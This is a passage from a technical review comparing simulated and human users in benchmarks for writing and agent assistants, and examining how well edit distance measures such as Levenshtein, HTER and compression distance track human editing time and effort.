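Gröner and Chiou leave open whether the human experiment or the simulation is closer to the truth, since fatigue, slow loading and the exclusions could have distorted the human results, and GPT-4o's habits could have distorted the simulated ones. They present their work as a cautionary tale rather than a general case against simulated participants, and they found the simulation useful for choosing conditions before recruiting anyone. Their reading seems fair, because the study is good evidence that this simulated editor writes differently from people, but much weaker evidence about which algorithm would be better for people.

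### Other experiments in which systems learn from people's edits

Two years before PRELUDE, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar loop with people in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022). The experiment was part of HALIE, their framework for evaluating how people work with language models. In each session, a crowd worker edited ten one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each article and its edited summary then went into the prompt as an example for later summaries. The study had 39 workers, who could take part more than once, and 20 sessions with each of four models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jumbo.

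The table gives average lengths and edit distances in words. The last column shows how strongly workers agreed, on a five-point scale, that the assistant improved as they edited more summaries.

| Model | Draft length | Edited length | Edit distance | Perceived improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 17.7 | 25.1 | 12.4 | 2.60 |
| Davinci | 17.0 | 25.1 | 14.2 | 2.10 |
| Jumbo | 14.8 | 25.3 | 15.1 | 2.40 |
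| TextBabbage | 20.1 | 32.6 | 16.3 | 2.15 |

Over the ten summaries, people edited TextDavinci's drafts less and less, but edited TextBabbage's more. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that TextDavinci was better at learning users' preferences from the examples. This is plausible, and fatigue alone can't easily explain the pattern, because fatigue should have reduced editing with both models. But the model was given examples from the user in every session, so it isn't clear how much they helped. The workers didn't notice much improvement, since their average agreement was below the middle of the scale for every model.

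They were also editing for relevance, coherence and consistency with the article, not for a personal style. TextDavinci may therefore have learned what makes a good summary in this task without learning anything specific to the user.

People made every model's summaries longer, by 7 to 13 words on average. The added length accounts for more than half of the edit distance in each row. Many of Gröner and Chiou's participants shortened their drafts, but they had started with whole paragraphs, not single sentences. A simulated editor that matches people's edits for one kind of draft may therefore not match them for another.

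HALIE also suggests that heavily edited drafts aren't necessarily worse. People edited TextBabbage's drafts the most, but crowd workers who hadn't done any editing rated those drafts the most relevant and judged 89% of them consistent with the article, compared with 56% to 65% for the other models. The people who edited the drafts found TextDavinci the most helpful. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles, which probably kept its facts right but may have made its drafts less useful starting points.

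A translation study made the comparison that HALIE lacks, between systems that learn from the user and systems that don't. In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017) had 29 translation students correct German machine translations of English patent titles and abstracts. For each document, one student corrected the output of a fixed system, and another corrected the output of a system that updated itself after every sentence. No student saw the same document under both conditions, so familiarity with a text couldn't favor either system.

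Learning reduced the edit rate, which is roughly edits per word, from 35.5% to 30.5%, and reduced keystrokes and mouse clicks by about 17%. Both reductions were highly significant. Editing time fell by only about 4%, which wasn't significant. Practice had a much larger effect on editing time, with students about 29% faster on the fifth day than on the first.

Karimova and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than Gröner and Chiou's or HALIE's that a system can learn from people's edits, because it has a control condition and more than 4,500 edited sentences. However, patent translation leaves less room for taste than writing for children. The learning system's output also moved closer to the professional translations in the granted patents, so at least part of what it learned was how patents sound in German, which is useful to any translator. The experiment shows that a system can learn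 from edits when people make similar corrections, but not that it can learn personal style.

*PersonaMail* (2026) reports a trial more closely related to personal style. Its email assistant learns from manual edits and turns them into one-click fixes, such as "remove the pleasantries". Sixteen people wrote a difficult email with Google's Gemini and Gmail, then three related emails with PersonaMail. Revising took an average of 9 minutes 22 seconds with Gemini and Gmail, 7 minutes 30 seconds on first use of PersonaMail, and 4 minutes 37 seconds on later uses. People's ratings of the emails didn't differ significantly across the three rounds with PersonaMail, so they don't seem to have saved time by accepting worse results.

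The one-click fixes accounted for about a third of the revisions on later uses, so learning from edits may well have helped. But people were also getting used to the program, as the researchers acknowledge, and the later emails resembled the first. PersonaMail also reused settings that people had saved for particular recipients and situations, which could have improved the drafts without any learning from edits. Nobody wrote a second or third email with Gemini and Gmail, and separating these effects would have required a group that used PersonaMail with its learning turned off.

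### Editing towards one's own style

In all the PRELUDE-style studies, the editor works from someone else's description of a style or an audience. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied people editing towards their own style. Their 81 participants chose texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They edited some from drafts that a language model had written using details they provided, and wrote the others without AI.

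The researchers compared styles with a model that turns each text into a vector and is meant to place texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own style, and more so than towards other participants' styles. The edits therefore contained information about personal style that an agent could learn from. But the edited drafts remained much closer to the language model's style than to the participant's unassisted writing. They were also more similar to other people's edited drafts than to the participant's own unassisted writing.

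The participants rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in the future. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have overlooked traces of the model's style or not cared about them. The measurements may also exaggerate the gap between edited and unassisted texts, because participants did different writing tasks with and without AI, and the researchers had only two unassisted texts per person for comparison.

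An edited text is therefore a poor sample of how the user writes, and an agent that copies it will mostly copy the language model. The changes are more informative than the whole text, but many were much more specific than anything in PRELUDE's profiles. People replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", switched to British spelling, or added religious language to a eulogy. They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, and an agent could easily mistake these corrections for style preferences.

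People may also make too few edits to learn from. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion on an issue. The plan for the first study was to analyze edit distance, but edits were "much rarer and smaller" than expected, so the main analysis recorded only whether a person had made any edits.

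## How simulated users compare with people in other assistant tasks

The experiments that compared simulated editors with human ones, by Gao and colleagues and by Gröner and Chiou, were small. Researchers have made much larger comparisons in tutoring, customer service and ordinary chat. The simulated users in these studies write messages to an assistant rather than edit its drafts, so the results apply only partly to editing.

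### Three standards of validity

How good a simulator has to be depends on what researchers want to conclude from it.

- *Same ranking.* The agents finish in the same order with simulated users as with people. This is enough for choosing between two assistants.
- *Same size of effect.* The differences between agents are also as large as they are with people. Any claim about how much editing an assistant saves needs this.
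- *Same individual behaviour.* The simulator responds to a given draft as a particular person would. This matters most when an agent learns from the edits, because it learns from what they contain.

Suppose agents A and B each draft an email that is one paragraph too long, and B's email also has the wrong greeting. A person deletes the extra paragraph from both and corrects B's greeting, which takes 40 token changes for A and 43 for B. A simulated editor with the same preferences rewords most of both emails, making 90 changes for A and 180 for B. Agent A correctly ranks first either way, but its advantage is 90 token changes per email with the simulated editor and only three with the person. An agent that studied the reworded emails would also have trouble inferring that the user mainly wanted the extra paragraph removed.

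### Whether assistants rank the same

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, made the comparison closest to writing benchmarks. They had 107 crowd workers hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. The assistant tutored the worker in maths in about half of these, and helped the worker write an email, a blog post or a creative piece in the rest. The workers rated the assistant from 1 to 10 at the end. In the simulation, GPT-4o played the user and a later version of GPT-4o gave the ratings.

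The plain simulator received the task and basic background, such as the email's recipient. Other versions also received a user profile that GPT-4o had extracted from a real worker's conversation. A full profile covered what the worker knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted with the assistant, such as whether they gave brief answers or kept asking for small changes.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings of the conversations. A correlation of 1 means that both rank everything in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The profile columns show the versions that Dou and colleagues found best, which were interaction style alone for tutoring and the full profile for documents. Each of the 27 groups combines one assistant with one difficulty level or one type of document.

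| What the ratings are averaged over | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, profile | Documents, plain | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single conversations) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues conclude from the 27 groups, where profiles clearly helped, that simulators can stand in for people. But someone choosing an assistant needs the last row, which compares how simulators and people ranked the nine assistants. Even the plain simulator's ranking was almost exactly the same as people's for tutoring, but neither simulator's ranking was close to theirs for documents.

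The document result, a Spearman correlation of 0.37 across nine assistants, is low because the simulator couldn't order seven assistants that people had barely distinguished. People gave those seven average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and rated only the two small Phi-3 models lower. The simulator also rated Phi-3 medium far below the rest, which is why the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.93. With so few assistants, the Spearman correlation is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The simulator's ratings of the finished documents agreed better with people's, with a correlation across assistants of 0.90 when it had the full profile and 0.57 when it had none.

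Similarly, an editing benchmark can probably identify an agent that writes badly, but its ranking of several good agents needs checking with people.

The benefit of profiles may not carry over to benchmarks with invented users. Dou and colleagues drew each profile from a conversation with a real person, whereas PRELUDE's hidden preference profiles aren't based on particular people. PRELUDE's profiles also describe only the text a user wants, not how patient the user is or how much the user typically changes.

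That second kind of information may matter as much as the first. When Dou and colleagues gave the plain simulator only a message-length range taken from the worker's own messages, its correlation for documents over the 27 groups rose from 0.55 to 0.71, and the full profile gave no higher correlation.

### Whether differences are the right size

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how often an agent succeeds with people and with simulated users. In the study, 451 people played customers in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes flights or handles returns. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

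People worked with only one agent in this study, so it can't show whether a simulator would rank several agents correctly. If every agent gained the same 14 points, the ranking and the differences between agents would stay the same. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks, and found that the error varied with task difficulty. Simulated users made the agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. An agent that is strong on hard tasks could therefore lose its lead over one that is strong on moderately difficult tasks. The simulators were also a worse substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American English than for other participants. Changing the model that simulated the user changed success rates by up to 9 percentage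 points.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes between a simulator's level, which is how often it objects to the assistant overall, and its sensitivity, which is how much more often it objects when the assistant challenges something the user has said. The study compares simulated replies with the real next message in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. When challenged, its main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less than people did, and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to people.

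A simulated editor's level is how much it edits on average, and its sensitivity is how much more it edits a worse draft. Only an error in sensitivity distorts the difference between agents. PRELUDE's GPT-4 editor seems to get both wrong. Unlike the GPT simulator, which is not sensitive enough, it seems too sensitive, since the gap between CIPHER and the oracle agent was much wider with GPT-4 as the editor than with people.

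Simulated users' ratings also contain errors. When Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 more closely, its ratings were too high by 1.11 points on a short scale for how human the agent seemed, and by 0.83 for whether a customer would use the agent again. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly too low. A language model's approval is therefore a doubtful substitute for a person's, although PRELUDE's acceptance check seems, if anything, stricter than people are.

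### Whether simulated users act like people

The clearest finding across these studies is that a language model playing a user writes longer messages than people do. In tutoring, workers' messages averaged 16 words and the plain simulator's averaged 90. In document creation, the averages were 33 and 124. Adding profiles reduced the simulator's averages to 24 words in tutoring and 58 in document creation.

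Zhou and colleagues found the same in customer service, along with other habits that distinguish GPT-4o from people.

| Share of the user's messages that... | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also volunteered details such as order numbers before the agent asked, and they rarely got angry. Zhou and colleagues identified these features by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate.

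Predicting what one particular person will do is even harder. The correlations for single conversations in Dou and colleagues' study were below 0.4, but people also often disagreed with each other. In 186 cases, two workers had written about the same topic with the same assistant. Their ratings differed in 78% of these pairs, and by more than one point in 42%. A simulator would need to know a great deal about each person to match every rating.

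A more humanlike simulator also doesn't necessarily produce ratings that correlate better with people's. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o guess which of two conversations involved a real user. In document creation, the simulator that was hardest to detect had a length range and an interaction-style profile, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.64 over the 27 groups. The full-profile simulator was much easier to detect, but its correlation was 0.70.

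### Models trained to imitate users

One possible reason for these habits is that the models simulating users have been trained to be assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's messages instead. They trained it on about 344,000 WildChat conversations, giving it a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted in each.

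UserLM-8b behaved much more like the people in a separate collection of conversations than GPT-4o did. Its opening messages were as varied as people's. A detector of AI-written text gave real users' messages an average score of 90% for being human, compared with 80% for UserLM-8b's and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b was also far better at ending a conversation when a person would have. When the assistant suggested doing something else, UserLM-8b kept to its original request 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. Larger assistant models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

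Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring maths and programming problems to an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no people did these tasks, so it could be too low. UserLM-8b often added demands that weren't in the original problem, such as a particular name for a function, which might have made the tasks harder than they would be with real users.

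Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8b and three other models trained to simulate users or behave like people, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor understanding of the customer's instructions. UserLM-8b also sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. On the researchers' 0-to-100 index of overall resemblance to people, UserLM-8b scored 62, GPT-4o 71 and the best simulator 76. One group of people scored 93 when compared with the others.

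The two studies can both be right because their simulated users have different tasks. Naous and colleagues' model has to sound like a typical user with a loosely defined goal, while a τ-bench customer has to follow a page of specific instructions. A simulated editor is closer to the τ-bench customer, since it must apply a particular profile to a particular text. UserLM-8b was also trained on messages rather than edits, so it would be a risky replacement for GPT-4 in PRELUDE. A model trained on people's edits would be more promising.

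Training may help more with ratings. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators rated the assistants after every turn of Dou and colleagues' real conversations. At every model size, their average ratings agreed better with the workers' ratings than prompted models' ratings did. A similar model might improve the acceptance check, where the editor only has to judge a draft.

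### Too easy in conversation, too demanding in editing

In customer service, simulated users mostly make an agent look better than it is. With edit-distance cost, they seem to make it look worse, because GPT-4 edits more heavily than people do.

Being obliging and thorough could explain both results. A simulated customer with these habits makes the agent's job easier by stating everything the agent needs, while a simulated editor raises the agent's edit-distance cost by applying every part of its profile to every sentence. If such edits are also easier to learn from, as Gröner and Chiou argue, a simulated editor may overstate both how much editing a draft needs and how quickly an agent can learn to write drafts that need less.

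The agent also learns from the simulated editor, so an unrealistic editor can affect the ranking too. Dou and colleagues couldn't detect this problem because their assistants didn't learn from one conversation to the next. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested for it by training the same assistant with different simulated users and having 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from WildChat to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57% of the time.

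These gains are modest, and the assistants learned from conversation rather than edits. But training with a role-playing model brought no detectable benefit to the people who used the assistants, and the editors in PRELUDE and its successors are all role-playing models. Misra and colleagues' agents, which learned from thousands of simulated edits, would be good candidates for the same kind of test with people.

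### Counting corrections instead of tokens

For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 109 programming tasks from recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In each task, a simulated user based on the person in the original session follows a new agent's work. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user stays silent by default but can send a message.

The benchmark reports the agent's success separately from two measures of what the simulated user did. *Intent Coverage* checks the simulator by combining how completely its messages express the original user's requests (70% of the score) with how well they stay within those requests (30%). The simulator scored between 0.70 and 0.72 with six of the seven agents and 0.68 with the seventh. It therefore seems to have asked roughly the same things of every agent, so a difference in success probably comes from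 the agents.

*User Correction* measures how much steering the agent needed:

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\, N_{\text{nudge}}.$$

User Correction counts a correction, which states that something is wrong or missing, as 1 (such as "The login page still crashes"). A nudge, which only hints at a problem, counts as 0.2 (such as "Are you sure this works for empty files?"), and new requests and neutral questions count as 0. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with an average User Correction of 1.38, and MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with 2.17. Across the seven agents, the correlation between success and User Correction was −0.92.

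Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that better agents need less help. It is weaker evidence that the count measures a person's effort, because an agent that makes more mistakes almost by definition gives the simulator more to correct. They also asked four people to pick the real user from pairs of sessions. The four chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This shows that the simulated messages are believable, but not that a real user would have intervened equally often with the new agent.

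An editing benchmark could adopt both measures. For a version of Intent Coverage, a judge would check which missing preferences each edit adds and which changes are unrelated to the profile. Unrelated changes, such as GPT-4 making the robbers tiptoe in a children's story, would lower the score. If the editor made more unrelated changes to one agent's drafts than to another's, the two agents' edit-distance costs wouldn't be comparable.

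A correction count would treat "use bullet points" as one correction, whether the summary has 50 tokens or 500. It would reduce the penalty for wording that the editor changes only out of habit, and it might be closer to how a user thinks about a draft. But it would give a missing greeting the same weight as a report that needs restructuring, and it would depend on a language model to divide each edit into corrections. It would be best to report it alongside edit distance.

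Telling a simulated editor to behave more like a person can make it less humanlike overall. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but the overall resemblance score fell from 71 to 65. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

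*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, uses a design that would suit such a check. Each participant has a simulated twin, which receives that person's demographics, stated values and own instructions to the assistant. The twin ranks four assistants, either after reading the person's conversations with them or after holding its own. An editing study could likewise give each twin the same drafts as the person, then let it work with a fresh agent for many rounds. Differences between the twin and the person on the shared drafts would come from how the twin edits, while differences that appeared only in the later rounds would come from what the agent learned from those edits.

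Coding sessions also suggest that simulated users should both make edits and send messages. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found that 59% of the sessions in SWE-chat, the largest source of Wu and colleagues' tasks, included changes to the code attributed to the user. Wu and colleagues' simulator can only send messages, so User Correction misses any problem that a person would fix by hand without mentioning it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAsset*, examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from SWE-chat and found that 135 pointed out a problem without stating what the user wanted instead. An edit shows what the user wanted but not why, so a simulated user that could both edit a draft and comment on it would give the agent both the desired change and the reason for it.

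## Editing logs and whether edit distance tracks effort

Moving a 20-token sentence adds up to 40 tokens to the edit-distance cost, but the user only has to cut and paste once. Deleting an 80-token paragraph adds 80 and takes one selection and one keystroke, while correcting a wrong figure adds about 1 and may require a search through old records. Reading a draft carefully and leaving it unchanged takes time but adds nothing to the agent's cost.

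These cases show that edit distance can be a poor measure of effort, but they don't show how often this happens. Most edits may be ordinary rewording, where changing more words takes longer. If so, such cases would hardly affect a total over 200 drafts. Checking this requires timed records of people editing.

### Timed edits of model suggestions

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 63 crowd workers writing stories and essays with GPT-3 in 1,445 sessions. Writers could press a key to see five suggested continuations, accept one and edit it. They asked for suggestions about 12 times a session, accepted one 72% of the time, and wrote 73% of the final text themselves. The average session lasted 11.2 minutes, but session length is a weak measure of effort here because the instructions required at least ten minutes of writing. The logs are more useful for timing individual edits, since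 they record the time of every insertion, deletion and cursor movement.

*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used these logs to compare how long people spent revising a suggestion with how much they changed it. Character-level Levenshtein distance had a Pearson correlation of 0.587 with editing time, accounting for about 34% of the variation, and a Spearman correlation of 0.684. The paper's own measure, which weights each change by its kind, had a Pearson correlation of 0.686, accounting for about 47% of the variation, and a Spearman correlation of 0.786.

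A language model calculates the weighted distance as follows.

1. It compares the suggestion with the final text and lists the additions, deletions and modifications that turn one into the other, with a preference for lists that score low.
2. For each thing or concept added or changed, it gives 3 points if a person might have to look it up (a name, a technical term, an exact number or date) and 1 point if not.
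3. It gives 0 to 2 points for changes to the surrounding phrasing, depending on how substantial they are. Deletions count only here.
4. It adds up the points.

In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a sentence gives the temperature of an experiment as 273 K instead of 298 K. Levenshtein distance counts the correction as a change of a few characters, but the writer may have to check laboratory records to make it. The weighted distance gives the correction 3 points, compared with 1 for replacing an everyday noun. This is closer to the real effort, but a search can easily take a hundred times as long as retyping a noun. The weighted distance rightly gives a low score to deleting a long paragraph. It may still give a high score to moving a sentence, because the list of permitted changes doesn't include moves and the model might count every technical term in the sentence as newly added.

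Fang and colleagues chose the weights themselves and wrote them into the prompt. They don't describe fitting the weights to the editing times, but they also don't say how many edits the correlations cover or whether they tested the finished prompt on separate logs. A handful of round numbers leaves little room for overfitting, but researchers can keep revising a prompt's wording until the results improve.

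The logs are also an odd test for this measure, because its main feature is the extra weight on facts and technical terms, and crowd workers' stories probably contain few of either. The improvement may come from something else, such as the low weight on deletions. The model can also miscount. In the prompt's worked example, it adds 1 point for changing "protein" to "The protein", although the suggestion already begins with "The protein".

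Fang and colleagues then had 30 people, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, write with four versions of an assistant that ran on GPT-5.1. The table gives the average time, the share of suggestions accepted, and the average rating of how much effort the task took. The effort averages are calculated here from the published counts, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher is better.

| Assistant | Minutes | Accepted | Effort rating |
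|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to requests | 46.4 | none offered | 2.8 |
| Offers suggestions based on the nearby text | 32.9 | 18.6% | 4.2 |
| Also uses the writer's earlier reactions | 31.1 | 21.6% | 5.1 |
| Also adapts its timing and strategy | 31.3 | 27.9% | 5.2 |

Offering suggestions unprompted saved a lot of time. Among the three assistants that did so, the acceptance rate rose by half and the effort rating improved by almost a point, but the time fell by less than 5%. People apparently found the work easier without finishing much sooner, so a benchmark that predicted time well could still miss part of what makes editing tiring. Fang and colleagues don't report the weighted distance for these 30 people's edits, so the study doesn't test that measure.

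### A distance based on copied passages

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, took a different approach, borrowed from file compression. The compression algorithm LZ77 reads a text from left to right and divides it into phrases, making each phrase the longest one it can find earlier in the text. A repetitive text therefore needs few phrases. If $LZ(S)$ is the number of phrases in the draft $S$, and $S \mid T$ is the draft followed by a separator and the edited text $T$, the distance is

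$$d(S \to T) = LZ(S \mid T) - LZ(S).$$

The compression distance is the number of extra phrases needed to write out the edited text when the draft is available to copy from. If the user only moved the last sentence to the front or deleted a paragraph from the middle, the edited text consists of two passages from the draft, so the distance is about 2, not counting the separator. A newly written paragraph adds much more because it needs many short phrases. Correcting a figure needs one phrase for the text before it, one for the text after it and a few for the figure itself. The compression distance handles moves and deletions well, but it is still small for a corrected figure, even though finding the right figure may take the user a lot of effort.

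To test it, Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 200 accounting questions in French. Four accounting experts then each corrected all the answers, using a reference text for each question, which produced 800 timed edits. Each time ran from when an expert received an answer until they submitted the corrected version, so it included reading.

The compression distance had a correlation of 0.71 with editing time, compared with 0.68 for Levenshtein distance. Devatine and Abraham then added the reference text to the draft before calculating the distances, so that passages the experts had pasted from it would count as copied. This raised the compression distance's correlation to 0.81 and lowered Levenshtein's to 0.59. Levenshtein distance now included deleting the whole reference text, so it is fairer to compare each measure's best result, 0.81 against 0.68. The compression distance is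 clearly better in that comparison, but only because it could account for pasted text. Benchmarks compare just the draft and the edited version, and the two measures were nearly equal when calculated that way.

The table lists the Pearson correlations with editing time from both studies, and Devatine and Abraham's results for translations by five people. BERTScore measures similarity, so its correlations should be negative.

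| Measure | Stories and essays | Accounting answers | Accounting answers, with reference text | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Compression distance | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Weighted distance | 0.69 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| BERTScore | −0.47 | −0.63 | −0.56 | −0.41 to −0.32 |

Levenshtein distance does about as well as the compression distance except where people could paste from a known source. The translators' software didn't directly support moving blocks of text, so a distance that handles moves couldn't do much better on the translations.

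Devatine and Abraham also had Claude edit the answers with different instructions. When they told it to work as quickly as possible, or to keep the answer's structure, the compression distance was lower than with free editing, and rose only about 0.75 to 0.81 times as fast across answers. Asking a simulated editor to be quick thus seems to reduce its editing somewhat, but probably not enough to close the gap between GPT-4 and the people who edited for PRELUDE.

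### Time, keystrokes and thought in translation

Professional translators have corrected machine translations since long before chatbots, and researchers have timed them for nearly as long. *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) adopts a division of this work into temporal effort (time taken), technical effort (keystrokes and other operations) and cognitive effort (thinking).

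Edit distance and effort don't always change together. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that correcting a machine translation took 63% less time and 59% fewer keystrokes than translating from scratch. People also paused 63% fewer times, but their average pause was 12% longer and their pause before starting was 5% longer. They seem to have thought harder at each pause, even though they typed much less.

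The standard measure of editing in this field is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{shifts}}{\text{words in the edited text}}.$$

Unlike Levenshtein distance, HTER includes shifts, and *DivEMT* (2022) uses a version with them to compare translations into several languages. A shift moves a block of words of any length and counts as one edit, so moving a 20-word sentence adds 1 to the numerator instead of 40. HTER still measures long deletions and wrong figures as badly as Levenshtein distance does.

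Scarton and colleagues had five professional translators correct the same 1,047 passages, which 41 systems had translated from English into Spanish. The table shows each translator's average HTER and time, and three Spearman correlations: their HTER with their own time per word, their HTER with the other four's average time per word, and their own time with the others'.

| Translator | HTER | Seconds per word | HTER and own time | HTER and others' time | Own and others' time |
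|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 3.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.27 | 2.42 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.25 | 3.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.30 | 3.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| E | 0.30 | 4.23 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Within one translator's work, HTER is a fairly good guide to which passages take longest. It is usually somewhat worse at predicting other translators' times, but Translator A's own times predict those no better than A's HTER does. Edit distance therefore misses part of the variation in effort because people find different passages difficult, and no measure taken from one person's edits could correct for that.

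The averages are a bigger problem for converting edits into minutes. Translator C changed slightly less than translator B but took 51% longer per word, or about 12 minutes instead of 8 on a 200-word text.

Keystroke count predicted time per word better than HTER did, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.75 within translators. In Devatine and Abraham's analysis of the same records, Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.91 with keystrokes, but only 0.55 to 0.73 with time. When they pooled the translators and predicted unseen edits from Levenshtein distance alone, it explained 58% of the variation in keystrokes and 29% in time. Edit distance is thus a good measure of technical effort and a rougher one of temporal effort. *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites earlier work that found HTER limited as a measure of cognitive effort too, and reports that information about the individual editor helps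 predict editing time.

Dividing edit distance by length also affects how well it tracks effort. Devatine and Abraham report correlations of only 0.26 to 0.38 between edit rate and time, far below Scarton and colleagues' figures for the same translators. This is probably because Devatine and Abraham compared a rate per word with total time, which depends heavily on passage length. Raw edit distance should be compared with total time, and normalized edit distance with time per word. A benchmark that reports only normalized distance can't show how much total work the drafts require.

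Scarton and colleagues also calculated the edit rate by comparing the machine translations with existing translations that other people had written independently. This rate had a correlation of 0.30 with the average time per word, compared with 0.69 when they used the translators' edited versions. Distance to an edited draft therefore tracks effort much more closely, which supports the case against using edit distance in benchmarks such as PLUME, where the simulated user writes without seeing the draft.

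A mistake that takes little effort to fix can still be serious. Scarton and colleagues give the example of a review that should read "Do not buy this product" but lost the "not" in translation. Adding one word takes a moment, so edit distance and editing time are both low, but a reader would have understood the opposite of what the reviewer meant.

How much people edit also depends on what they think the job is. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), language technology specialists and people from the translation profession corrected machine translations, and the specialists' HTER was more than 10 points higher. The paper suggests that the translation group was more familiar with post-editing guidelines. If the edit rate can differ this much between two groups of people, the editing style researchers give a simulated editor could easily determine how much work an assistant appears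 to save.

### Timing single corrections

*Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) reports far more timings, though for a narrower task. Eight professional editors made 17,367 grammar corrections to 5,789 sentences. Each sentence appeared in its original form and in two versions that grammar software had already corrected, and a different editor received each version. The software cut the average editing time per sentence from 31 seconds to 27.

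Vadehra and colleagues predicted editing time from the number and types of edits and the length of the sentence, but their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.565 with the actual times. The average error was between 16 and 19 seconds, more than half the time a typical sentence took. This is worse than most results for whole passages, perhaps partly because the editors were told to make minimal changes and avoid rewriting. The amount of editing therefore varied little, so other influences on time mattered more.

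Dividing the edits into 24 types, such as spelling, punctuation and verb tense, raised the correlation only from 0.559, with the basic categories of replacements, missing words and unnecessary words, to 0.565. Paraphrasing had a much stronger association with time than spelling corrections did, and Vadehra and colleagues conclude that the type of edit matters, but knowing the types adds little once the number of edits and the sentence length are known. That small gain is some reason for caution about Fang and colleagues' larger one, although grammatical types don't separate facts that need checking from facts that don't.

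Vadehra and colleagues also found that deciding whether a sentence needed correcting took noticeable time. PRELUDE's cost omits this time, so two agents with equal costs could require different amounts of reading. For instance, one might write long drafts that usually need no edits, while the other writes short drafts that often need a small fix.

The researchers then ranked 33 grammar tools by predicted time and compared this ranking with people's rankings of the tools' quality. The rankings correlated strongly for one set of six tools, which people had ranked on two collections of text, but weakly or negatively for the other tools. A plain count of edits did about equally well. People had judged quality instead of editing time, and the edit counts came from independently written corrections instead of corrections to each tool's output, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether predicted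 time ranks tools by actual time.

### Ranking agents and estimating minutes

A correlation of about 0.6 sounds low, but it can be enough to rank two agents. Let $r$ be the correlation between edit distance and editing time, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of time across drafts. If the relationship is a straight line, a prediction for one draft has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

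For the difference between two agents' average times over $n$ drafts each, the typical error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1 - r^2)}{n}},$$

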